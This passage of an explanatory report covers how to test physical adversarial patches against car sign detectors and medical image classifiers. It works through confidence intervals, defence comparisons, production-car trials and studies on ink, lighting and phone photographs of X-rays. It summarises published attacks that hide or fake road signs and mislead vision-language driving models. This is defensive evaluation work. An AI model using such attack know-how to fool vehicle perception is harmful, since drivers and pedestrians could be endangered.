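The figures are also higher because, according to *DARTS*, the researchers picked samples that had done well in simulation. The paper gives slightly different rates, averaged over three runs: 92.82% for the altered signs, 52.50% for the logos and 96.51% for the blank signs. The researchers then ran the same videos through a second classifier that the signs were not made for, and reported only the best sign of each kind. Two of these scored above 96%, which makes transfer between models look more reliable than an average over both samples of each kind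 might have. The test is good evidence that printed signs can fool this software from a moving car, but it is only weak evidence of how often a newly made sign would.

### Exact intervals for small trials

A team that scores each run as a success or a failure can calculate an exact confidence interval for the success rate, even from very few runs. The usual method is the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its 95% interval excludes any success rate at which the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%.

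Suppose a patch works in three runs out of three. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is p³. Setting p³ = 0.025 gives p = 0.29, so the interval runs from about 29% to 100%. If the patch works in none of three runs, the same calculation with (1 − p)³ gives an interval from 0% to about 71%.

| Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
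| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 30 | 0 to 12% |

A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the whole 5% chance of error can be assigned to that limit. With no failures in n independent runs, the limit p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 runs without a failure. The same formula gives the 149 runs needed for the 2% limit in the stop-sign claim. A single failure in 59 runs raises the upper limit to about 8%. A team that plans to allow one failure needs 93 runs to establish the 5% limit.

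These intervals are cautious. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) shows that in small samples they contain the true value much more often than their stated confidence level. The Wilson method, a common alternative, usually gives narrower intervals. For a result of zero in ten, the Wilson interval ends at 28%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), while the exact interval ends at 31%. The small extra width is reasonable in a safety test.

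The exact method can't correct for dependent runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, notes that the method's guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. A team should therefore calculate separate intervals for day and dusk and never put frame counts from one drive into the formula.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials than people usually expect. In the 100-trial example, the 15-point gain has a 95% interval from about 1 to 29 points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per system. By the same calculation, detecting the difference between 45% and 60% requires about 173 trials per condition.

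Large effects need far fewer runs to detect. In the ten-run example from the trial day, the detector missed the sign nine times with the patch and three times with a white sheet. If the patch and the sheet were equally likely to cause a miss, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The two intervals in the table overlap, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference.

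Adding runs until the result looks convincing makes a false finding more likely. *Physical AI* describes a test designed for checking results as they come in, which reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without weakening the conclusion. The team has to choose such a method before the first run.

### When every run has the same outcome

Wang and colleagues also tested commercial cars on a rooftop, with three runs for each combination of car, sign and patch. The attack worked every time in 2 of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. They wrote that they could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations because the variance within each was zero.

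The zero comes from their estimate of the variance, and it doesn't mean that the result is certain or that its uncertainty is unknowable. A common formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed success rate. When p is 0 or 1, the margin is zero for any number of runs, so three successes in three would look as certain as three thousand in three thousand. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call such zero-width intervals misleading because they hide what other samples might have shown. The exact method avoids the problem. The two successful attacks have true success rates somewhere between about 29% and 100%, and each of the 28 unsuccessful ones could still work up to 71% of the time.

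The car with the two successful attacks recognised the bare stop sign in all three benign runs. If the patch had no effect, the chance that all three misses in six runs would fall on the patch runs is 1 in 20, the lowest that a comparison of three runs with three can give. The evidence for a real effect is somewhat stronger than this, because the four cars recognised bare signs in all 15 benign runs.

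Treating the overall success rate of 6.67% as 6 successes in 90 independent runs gives an interval of about 2.5% to 14%. But the three runs in each combination always agreed, so it is safer to count 2 successes in 30 combinations, which gives about 1% to 22%. Even so, Wang and colleagues repeated each test, whereas they say earlier studies of commercial cars tried each attack only once.

### Comparing a system before and after a defence

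A defence might remove suspicious patterns from the image or retrain the detector on patched examples. The team has to test the system with and without the defence, on both patched signs and clean scenes, to find out whether it helps. These invented figures are the share of signs that a detector misses.

| Test | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sign | 2% | 12% |
| Original patch | 60% | 25% |
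| Patch made with knowledge of the defence | 60% | 50% |

The defence cuts misses of the original patch by 35 percentage points, but it also makes the detector miss an extra 10% of bare signs. If one sign in a thousand has a patch, the defence prevents about 0.35 misses per thousand signs and causes about 100. Missing a patched sign may matter more, because an attacker may choose the most dangerous junction, but few buyers would accept this trade-off. Judging the defence by the attack gain alone would mislead them, since part of the fall from 58 points to 13 comes from the extra misses on bare signs. The test also needs clean scenes without any sign, to check whether the defence makes the detector report signs that aren't there.

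A defence should be scored by testing the system with and without it under the same conditions. In the 540 photographs taken for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 m, because the patches lost strength, not because of any defence. A team that tested the undefended system close up and the defended one at 9 m could credit a useless defence with a 25-point gain. The study lists its test distances as 3, 6 and 9 m, so it is unclear where the figure for 0 m comes from. It also grades light only on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes the light levels hard for another team to reproduce.

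When the detector doesn't control the car, the easiest way to keep light, distance and print identical is to record each run once and process the video with and without the defence. The runs in which the two versions give different results show whether the defence helped. Chance plays a larger part when the two versions are tested in separate runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one robot system succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of almost 19 percentage points, the second system still had an 11% probability of being better.

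The defences also ranked differently on the physical frames. On stored images, PAD, the program that mistook people for patches, had raised average precision from about 31% to 76%, averaged over 11 detectors. That almost matched the best of the nine defences compared. With printed patches, many of the others did better than PAD. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car. The researchers still concluded that defences which do well on stored images generally do well physically, but PAD was an exception, so a buyer can't assume this of any one product.

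Finding the patch does not guarantee that the detector will work. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, best restored detection. A test should therefore score whether the detector finds the person or sign, rather than how accurately the defence locates the patch.

Finally, an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence may design an adaptive attack, which aims to get past both the defence and the detector. In the same study, such attacks easily defeated a defence called SAC, while PAD held up relatively well. The researchers think this is because PAD's segmentation model is large and complex, which makes it hard to optimise a patch against PAD. That may protect PAD only until someone finds a better method of attack. If a trial tests a defence only against old patches, its report should state that the result covers only attackers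 who don't know about the defence.

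## From detector errors to vehicle behaviour

A detector's score measures how often it misses or misreads a sign, but not what the car does next. The car's response also depends on its other systems and on the driver, so testers have to include them to establish whether the detector's errors change how the complete car behaves.

### What can stop an error

| Part of the system | How it can stop an error | Where it fails |
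|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeps a sign on record through a few missed frames | Deletes the sign after a long gap, and can keep a false sign on record |
| Map | Supplies a sign that the camera missed | Lacks new and temporary signs |
| Radar or lidar | Detects a vehicle or pedestrian without the camera | Cannot read a sign |
| Planning and control | Rejects a path that conflicts with the route, and limits steering and braking | Accepts an error that looks plausible |
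| Emergency braking | Brakes for an object in the car's path | Ignores a missed stop sign if the junction is empty |
| Driver | Sees the sign and brakes | Reacts late, or trusts the car |

A safeguard helps much less if it relies on the same camera output as the system it is meant to check. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using a simulator and OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that supports more than 300 car models. The simulated car drove at 50 mph on a dry highway and caught up with slower traffic. Instead of showing it a patch, the researchers directly changed the program's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, or of the curve it should follow, by amounts that patches had caused in earlier work. They ran the tests without emergency braking, with emergency braking that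 used the corrupted estimate, and with emergency braking that had its own sensor.

The independent sensor was critical. Steering errors were harder to correct than errors in following distance, although very alert drivers prevented notably more of the resulting accidents. The safeguards could also interfere with each other. OpenPilot's limits block any command to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², which could weaken an emergency stop, so the researchers gave emergency braking priority over the limits. Because they injected the errors themselves, their results describe what happens after a patch has worked and don't measure how often patches work.

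Chen and colleagues assumed that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. In the stop-sign example, a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 m in that time. If the driver notices at the 40 m deadline that the car is not slowing down, and then brakes hard at 7 m/s², the car stops more than 8 m past the line. The driver is therefore a weak safeguard against a late miss, although an attentive driver would probably see the sign well before the deadline.

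### Published attacks in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, using RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks compared by distance in the section on scoring. They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

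A driving simulator then reproduced these error rates. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of the sign's detections at that distance. The rest of the system consisted of a tracker, a path planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and OpenPilot's speed control. Each combination had ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although they had succeeded in about 45% of frames on average. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and YOLO v3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames when it was 15 to 20 m away.

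The contrast between 45% and zero is less striking alongside the results for an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues also measured how often each detector found that sign, and averaging those rates over the same nine ranges gives the attack gain.

| Detector and attack | Missed, bare sign | Missed, attacked sign | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 4.8 points |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 8.6 points |
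| YOLO v3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 8.8 points |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2 points |

The average gain is only 8.5 points. Most of the apparent success came at distances where the detector also missed the bare sign. YOLO v2 never found the bare sign beyond 20 m, and between 10 and 20 m it found the sign with the RP2 pattern slightly more often than the bare one. The RP2 distance figures in the section on scoring come from the same measurements, so RP2's high success rate beyond 15 m is not enough to show that it is the greater danger there.

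The zero also covers fewer cases than it seems to. A later comparison in the paper includes only cases in which the car always stopped for the bare sign, which excludes YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. At those speeds, the detector did not detect even an unaltered sign from far enough away for the car to stop reliably.

The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. With FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car never ran the sign when it could brake at 6 m/s², which stops it in about 20 m. At 3.4 m/s², which stops it in about 36 m, it ran the sign in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The paper does not report how often the car ran the bare sign under the same conditions. Some of these failures might have happened without the attack, because YOLO v5 detected the bare sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m.

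Attacks on pedestrian detection had much more effect. A published T-shirt pattern, which the team digitally added to real videos, led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from zero for two of the three detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The finding that earlier attacks caused no system-level failure therefore holds for stop signs under the main settings, but not for pedestrians. Attacks that the team designed around the whole driving system were also much more effective than the earlier ones.

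The simulation may understate the risk because it treated misses in different frames as independent. Real misses cluster, which gives a tracker more chances to delete the sign. Wang and colleagues call testing commercial systems an important next step.

### The first test on a production car

By then, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman had tested printed signs on a production car (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different limit, without access to the car's own model. They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours of changing daylight. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

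Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen and printed only a small selection of the best, so the 40% is not the chance that a newly made sign would work. They counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no reaction to the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. The same outcome would count as a success in a test of hiding attacks. They also counted it as a success when some signs unexpectedly froze the sign-recognition system for about a minute.

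The test showed that a printed sign could mislead a production car at normal speeds. It used only one car, so it could not show whether other models had the same weakness.

### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

The largest comparison of production cars so far is the rooftop study that Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars of the 2023 or 2024 model years from popular brands. The paper calls them C1 to C4 and lists five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), as agreed with the manufacturers during disclosure.

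The team tested hiding attacks on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team had no access to the cars' models, so they used two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to make the attack patterns. Using three attacks on each surrogate gave six patterns for each pair, or 30 combinations in all.

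The researchers drove on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the tests between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each approach began about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise it, and the speed was 5 mph, the car park's limit. They ran every combination three times. The study measured what the dashboard displayed and did not measure whether the car braked. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it, which is when the driver needed the information.

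Two combinations hid the sign in every run, and the other 28 never did. Both hid the stop sign from car C2, one using RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB made on YOLO v5. C2 recognised the speed-limit sign with all six patterns.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to other models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%, yet one of its patterns worked every time on C2. A tester could not have predicted from the published rates which pattern would be dangerous to which car.

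The low rate is unlikely to be due to poor copies of the attacks. The original code was not public, so the team rebuilt all three attacks and repeated the original tests. RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and SIB did better than its paper had reported. Still, 6.67% and 51.6% are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames and the rooftop study counted whole drives past a sign.

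Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes the sales of all five possible brands, but they tested only four, which account for roughly 19% to 30% depending on which brand they left out. The estimate also assumes that every car a brand sells behaves like the one model tested, which is doubtful given that C2 responded so differently to two kinds of sign.

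### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that three of the cars store signs they have detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there every time, while C1 never did. Ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most, so these three cars must store signs in some other way. They discard a sign only after passing its position.

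Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. If a pattern hides the sign from 50 m to 20 m but then stops working for a second, the car registers the sign and the attack fails. The same memory helps appearing attacks, since one brief false detection is enough to put a sign on the dashboard.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two scores. They divide the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign:

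number of segments = detection distance ÷ (speed × time needed to memorise a sign)

If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in the m segments, then

hiding score = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing score = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five segments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment has a score of 0.9⁵, or 59%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each segment has a score of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Averaging success over frames makes the first attack look nine times as strong as the second.

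The team applied the hiding score to the three published attacks, using printed signs filmed outdoors. The first two columns show results for the detector that each attack targeted, and the last two show averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | Frames, targeted detector | Hiding score, targeted detector | Frames, other detectors | Hiding score, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
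| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 scores worse on the detector it targeted than on the others because it worked in only 10% of that detector's frames between 5 and 10 m, and a low success rate in one distance segment lowers the whole product. Multiplying does have an advantage over averaging, because where the detector cannot find even the bare sign, the attack's success rate is 100%, which raises an average but leaves a product unchanged.

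The score can also rank two attacks in the opposite order from their frame-level success. On the targeted detector, SIB's hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but its score was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. A refinement to RP2's appearing version raised its frame-level success by about 22 points but its score only from 98.2% to 100%, because the score was already close to the maximum.

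These scores depend heavily on how long a car takes to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough, but the true time may be much shorter. For RP2 on its targeted detector at 35 mph, the formula gives 20% if memorising takes a second and 4% if it takes half a second. The published scores are averages over memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph, so they are better for ranking attacks than for predicting how often one will work on a particular car.

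### Does memory explain the failures?

The hiding score averaged 12.6% on other detectors, much closer to the 6.67% on the rooftop than the published 51.6% was. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their own results offer limited support for that explanation.

| Car and sign | Remembers signs | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
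| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted all six patterns without memory, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. C1 may have a better detector, in which case its result does not disprove the memory explanation, but something other than memory clearly protected it and could also have protected C3 and C4. For speed-limit signs, we cannot compare cars with and without memory, because every car that recognised the signs had it.

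The formula also assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. This is unlikely when the print, camera and sunlight stay the same throughout the approach. If an attack always succeeded in either every segment or none, the hiding attack in the five-segment example would work in 90% of approaches instead of 59%, and the appearing attack in 10% instead of 41%. The real rates probably lie between these extremes, so the formula is likely to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks.

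The rooftop results suggest that chance played little part. If every combination had the same 6.67% chance of success in each run, the probability that each of the 30 combinations would give the same result in all three runs would be about 1 in 500. More likely, a few patterns reliably fool a particular car and most never do.

Testers could use the parked-car method to check whether the car's memory explains why the attack fails over a full approach. They would show the patched sign for one second from 10 m, hide it, and drive past to see whether the car had stored it, then repeat this from 20, 30 and 40 m. If the car stored the sign from some distances but not others, memory would explain the failure. If it stored the sign from every distance at which it recognises an unpatched sign, the patch never stopped the detector from recognising the sign, and memory is irrelevant.

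The low speed also made it much harder to hide a sign on the rooftop than on a road, according to the team's formula. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. With one-second segments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment scores about 10% over 22 segments and 66% over four. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal speed.

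Maps cannot explain the failures, because no map would have included temporary signs on a roof. On a real road, a map could give a car further protection. The study tested four cars, only in sunshine, and with three runs per combination, the result for each combination is very uncertain. The study is good evidence both that published success rates do not carry over to commercial cars in general and that at least one car on sale had a serious weakness.

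### A later test of appearing attacks

If the account of sign memory is right, appearing attacks should work much better on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested such attacks on two cars from leading brands. They printed images that were meant to pass as graffiti or advertising but make the cars report a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. A researcher in the back seat watched the display. The team drove past ten times in each scenario, and between runs they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

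This fits the prediction, but the comparison with the rooftop study is loose. The attack was newer and transferred between models far better than SIB in digital tests, so it might have succeeded even on cars without memory. The account of the car test includes no runs with an ordinary poster in the same place, although a false speed limit of exactly 5 km/h is unlikely to appear by accident. The images also looked somewhat like signs. When the team showed people the stop-sign version, 21% thought it contained a real stop sign.

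Ma and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows the limits of the appearing score. They put their own image and three versions of earlier appearing attacks in front of a simulated car, ten times each. The car stopped unnecessarily every time for their image and never for the others. They explain that the car recognised the earlier images only at short range, too late to affect its driving. One brief detection may be enough to put a sign on a dashboard, but a false stop sign can make the car stop only if the car detects it early enough to brake. A test of appearing attacks should therefore record the distance of the first false detection as well as whether one occurred.

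The two production cars only displayed signs in this test, which did not measure whether they would have slowed down under driver assistance. That is probably more important, since a driver can ignore an absurd speed limit on a dashboard more easily than sudden braking on a motorway.

### End-to-end and vision-language systems

An end-to-end driving system uses one model to plan a path from camera images, often without reporting signs as a separate step. In that case, testers can't count missed detections, so they have to compare the car's path, speed and braking with those in matched benign runs.

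The rest of the software still affects how the car behaves. In Wong and colleagues' simulations, for example, GPS rules overruled some steering errors. Such rules may be less effective against attacks that stop the car, since a stationary car does not stray from its route. Stopping can also be dangerous, particularly on a fast road.

Tests on recorded drives leave out this interaction, because a planner's mistake cannot change the images that follow. *Off the Rails* (2026) used such recordings to test patches against several end-to-end planners, and one of these, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score. The paper attributes the small loss to the constraints on making a single patch for many scenes, not to general resistance, since the same planner did much worse when the attacker could alter the image data directly. A buyer who saw only the patch result might wrongly conclude that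 the planner was robust.

Closed-loop tests, in which each action affects the next image, are still rare in research on attacks against autonomous driving, according to *AD²* (2026). *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which the attack diverted simulated cars to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes, but the attack used a changing screen instead of a printed patch.

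For vision-language models, it is even less clear whether a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Fernandez and colleagues found that their patches misled the models for many frames in a row, and concluded that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not help. That is plausible, but they did not add such a filter to the system. They also counted recommendations, not collisions, so their success rates are closer to a detector's score than to a crash rate.

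None of these studies tested a printed patch on a production car driven by an end-to-end or vision-language model. The nearest physical evidence is the Karlsruhe trial, in which a research car sometimes drove on towards a red light, but the car used a separate traffic-light detector and a map.

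## Testing medical image models against marks, lighting and distance

A car's camera records a sign many times, but a model that assesses moles often gets only one photograph, and a clinician may be the only check on its answer. Poor lighting or a surgeon's purple ink around the mole can spoil that photograph. Researchers have studied the effects of lighting and ink in some detail, but they have studied printed patches far less in medicine than on the road.

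### How physical changes get into medical images

| Kind of image | What can change it | Who could cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held photograph of skin, a wound or an eye | Room light, distance, angle, ink, dressings, stickers | The patient, or anyone who takes the picture |
| Endoscopy | Distance from the tissue, fluid, glare from wet surfaces | Mainly the doctor doing the examination |
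| Photograph of an X-ray film or screen | Reflections, tilt, moiré, screen settings, marks on the film | Anyone who handles the film or the phone |
| CT and other closed scanners | Movement, metal, scanner settings | Someone with access to the scanner room |

An endoscope is a thin tube with a camera and a lamp that a doctor passes into the body. Room light hardly matters, but the light on the tissue changes with its distance from the lamp, as the light on a road sign changes with its distance from a car's headlights.

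A CT scanner builds its image from X-rays, which pass almost unhindered through paper and ordinary ink, so a printed pattern taped to a patient's chest would barely show. Most published attacks on scans alter the finished file instead. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on invisible changes of this kind. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists an attack that cut a model's accuracy on X-rays and CT scans by up to 90%. Another attack, which changed a single pixel, cut accuracy on a different dataset by only 2% to 3%. These are not physical tests, so they don't measure the effects of light, distance or ink.

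### Printed patches in clinical settings

There is very little published evidence on printed patches in clinics. In the closest test, *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* (2025), researchers attached transparent stickers with a computed pattern to phone cameras rather than to patients. They tested three apps, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds*. On images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the attack's success rate reached 50% to 80% across the apps. The researchers believe they were the first to show such a weakness in medical apps already in use.

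The sticker was not an adversarial patch, because it sat on the phone's camera lens and was meant to go unnoticed. The attacker needs access to the phone instead of the patient's skin. A repeat of the test should include a plain transparent sticker as a control, because any film over a lens can blur the picture or lower its contrast.

A patch defence proposed for medical imaging may not have been tested against patches on medical images. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) presents a classifier that filters out suspicious regions, and names medical imaging as a use. The classifier was right 46.3% of the time with four patches in the corners of the image, and 79.8% without patches. The patches were digital and the images came from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so a hospital can't use the 46.3% to predict how the classifier would handle a printed patch on a patient.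 The medical part of the paper covers naturally occurring flaws in X-rays, such as scanner noise.

In a first clinical trial, researchers could use the same controls as in the road trials, photographing the same mole alone, beside a plain sticker, and beside an adversarial patch the same size as the sticker.

### Surgical ink and false alarms

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. Before surgery, they often mark the spot with gentian violet, a purple dye. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how the dye affected a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The study used images of 130 lesions: 23 melanomas and 107 naevi, or harmless moles. The classifier assessed each lesion without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out. The counts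 below were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Images | Melanomas found | Naevi wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 58 of 107 (54.2%) |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 (100%) | 3 of 107 (2.8%) |

The ink added 41 false alarms, a rise of 38 percentage points, although nobody had designed the marks to mislead the classifier. Ink raised the melanoma scores in general, so the extra melanoma detected does not show that the classifier improved. A lower threshold could have had the same effect. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate ink with cancer because melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than naevi did.

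Cropped images also gave better results than images that had never had ink, so something else in the surrounding skin was probably causing false alarms too. But cropping can't remove ink from the lesion itself. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes such marks and provides hand-drawn outlines of every black, purple, green, red or blue ink mark in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. Developers can use the outlines to train software that finds ink, and testers can use them to pick out marked images. However, marked and unmarked images in a stored collection usually show different lesions, so photographing the same lesion before and after marking is still a better test of the ink's effect.

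### Repeated photographs of the same mole

Even without ink, a classifier can give different answers for two photographs of the same mole. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers that distinguished melanomas from naevi at least as well as dermatologists on standard tests. They then ran the classifiers on 101 lesions from consecutive cases that clinics had sent to dermatologists for remote assessment. Clinics had photographed 79 of these lesions more than once during the same visit. The main classifier labelled 24 of the 79 (30%) suspicious in one picture and harmless in another.

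The pictures differed in angle and sometimes in magnification, and nobody had controlled the light or distance. The 30% therefore measures how often the answer depended on the picture, without identifying the cause.

Young and colleagues also rotated and flipped the images and changed their brightness and contrast. These edits changed the answer for 16 of the 101 lesions, and for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions across the test sets. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 1.4 percentage points, so many of the lesions that switched were probably already close to the threshold. A lesion counted as unstable if any edit changed the answer, so the count depends on how many edits the researchers tried and does not measure the chance that a single edit would change the answer.

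The test is easier than clinical use because Young and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test set, to match the dermatologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they would have caught). The threshold was 20.9% for the clinic cases and 31.0% for a set of high-quality images. A product in use normally has to use a threshold that its maker set before seeing the clinic's patients.

Training can reduce the problem, but more so for edited images than for real photographs. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested three methods of making classifiers more consistent. All three helped when images were changed artificially, but they helped only slightly across several photographs of the same lesion. A developer who reports only results on artificial changes may overstate the improvement for patients.

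These classifiers are old, so their error rates should not be used to estimate those of a current product. A newer review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026), concludes that current evidence does not support using phone apps alone to diagnose melanoma, and cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. Some of the evidence it relies on is also old. The systematic review by Freeman and colleagues (2020), *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, found nine small studies of six apps, and the apps could not assess many of the images. In those studies, clinicians chose the lesions and took the pictures, so results could well be worse for people photographing their own skin.

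### Photographs of chest X-rays

Many clinics still use X-ray film, and doctors often photograph an X-ray with a phone to ask a colleague's opinion. A model trained on digital X-rays then receives a picture with glare, tilt or moiré.

Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) built the *CheXphoto* dataset to test this. They showed 10,507 digital X-rays one after another on a monitor, while a phone on a tripod automatically photographed each one. After every 250 to 500 pictures they changed the conditions, for example by moving to another room, switching the lights, opening the blinds, turning the phone or swapping a matt screen for a glossy one. A physician also photographed 1,000 of the X-rays with a hand-held phone of another make, varying the angle and distance.

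Every photograph has an original file, so a tester can run a model on both and count how many answers change. The dataset also contains versions of the same 10,507 X-rays edited to simulate glare, moiré and tilt. Comparing a model's errors on the edited versions and the photographs would show whether the cheaper simulation predicts the physical result, as *AdvScene* did for patches.

The design makes it harder to tell which condition caused an error. The tripod phone photographed each X-ray once, so the pictures taken with the lights off show different patients from those taken with the lights on. Given the batch sizes, the 10,507 photographs cover only about 21 to 42 set-ups. Every picture has the lungs centred and fully in view, which a hurried doctor may not manage. Only 200 photographs, in the validation set, show real film on a light box.

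*CheXternal* (2021) tested eight models on the dataset's test photographs, which a physician had five seconds each to take, in imitation of a busy clinic. All eight did significantly worse on the photographs than on the original files, but only three did significantly worse than radiologists on average. This was a strict test of the models because the radiologists had read the original X-rays, while a colleague who receives a phone picture has to read the picture and might also do worse. The results support using some models on photographs, provided that somebody has first tested the particular model that way.

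### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if not treated in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, and it had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests.

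For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the model. It rejected pictures below a set quality to avoid unreliable results. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. For a retinal photograph, poor light can mean a room that is too bright, because the pupil shrinks and lets in less of the camera's flash.

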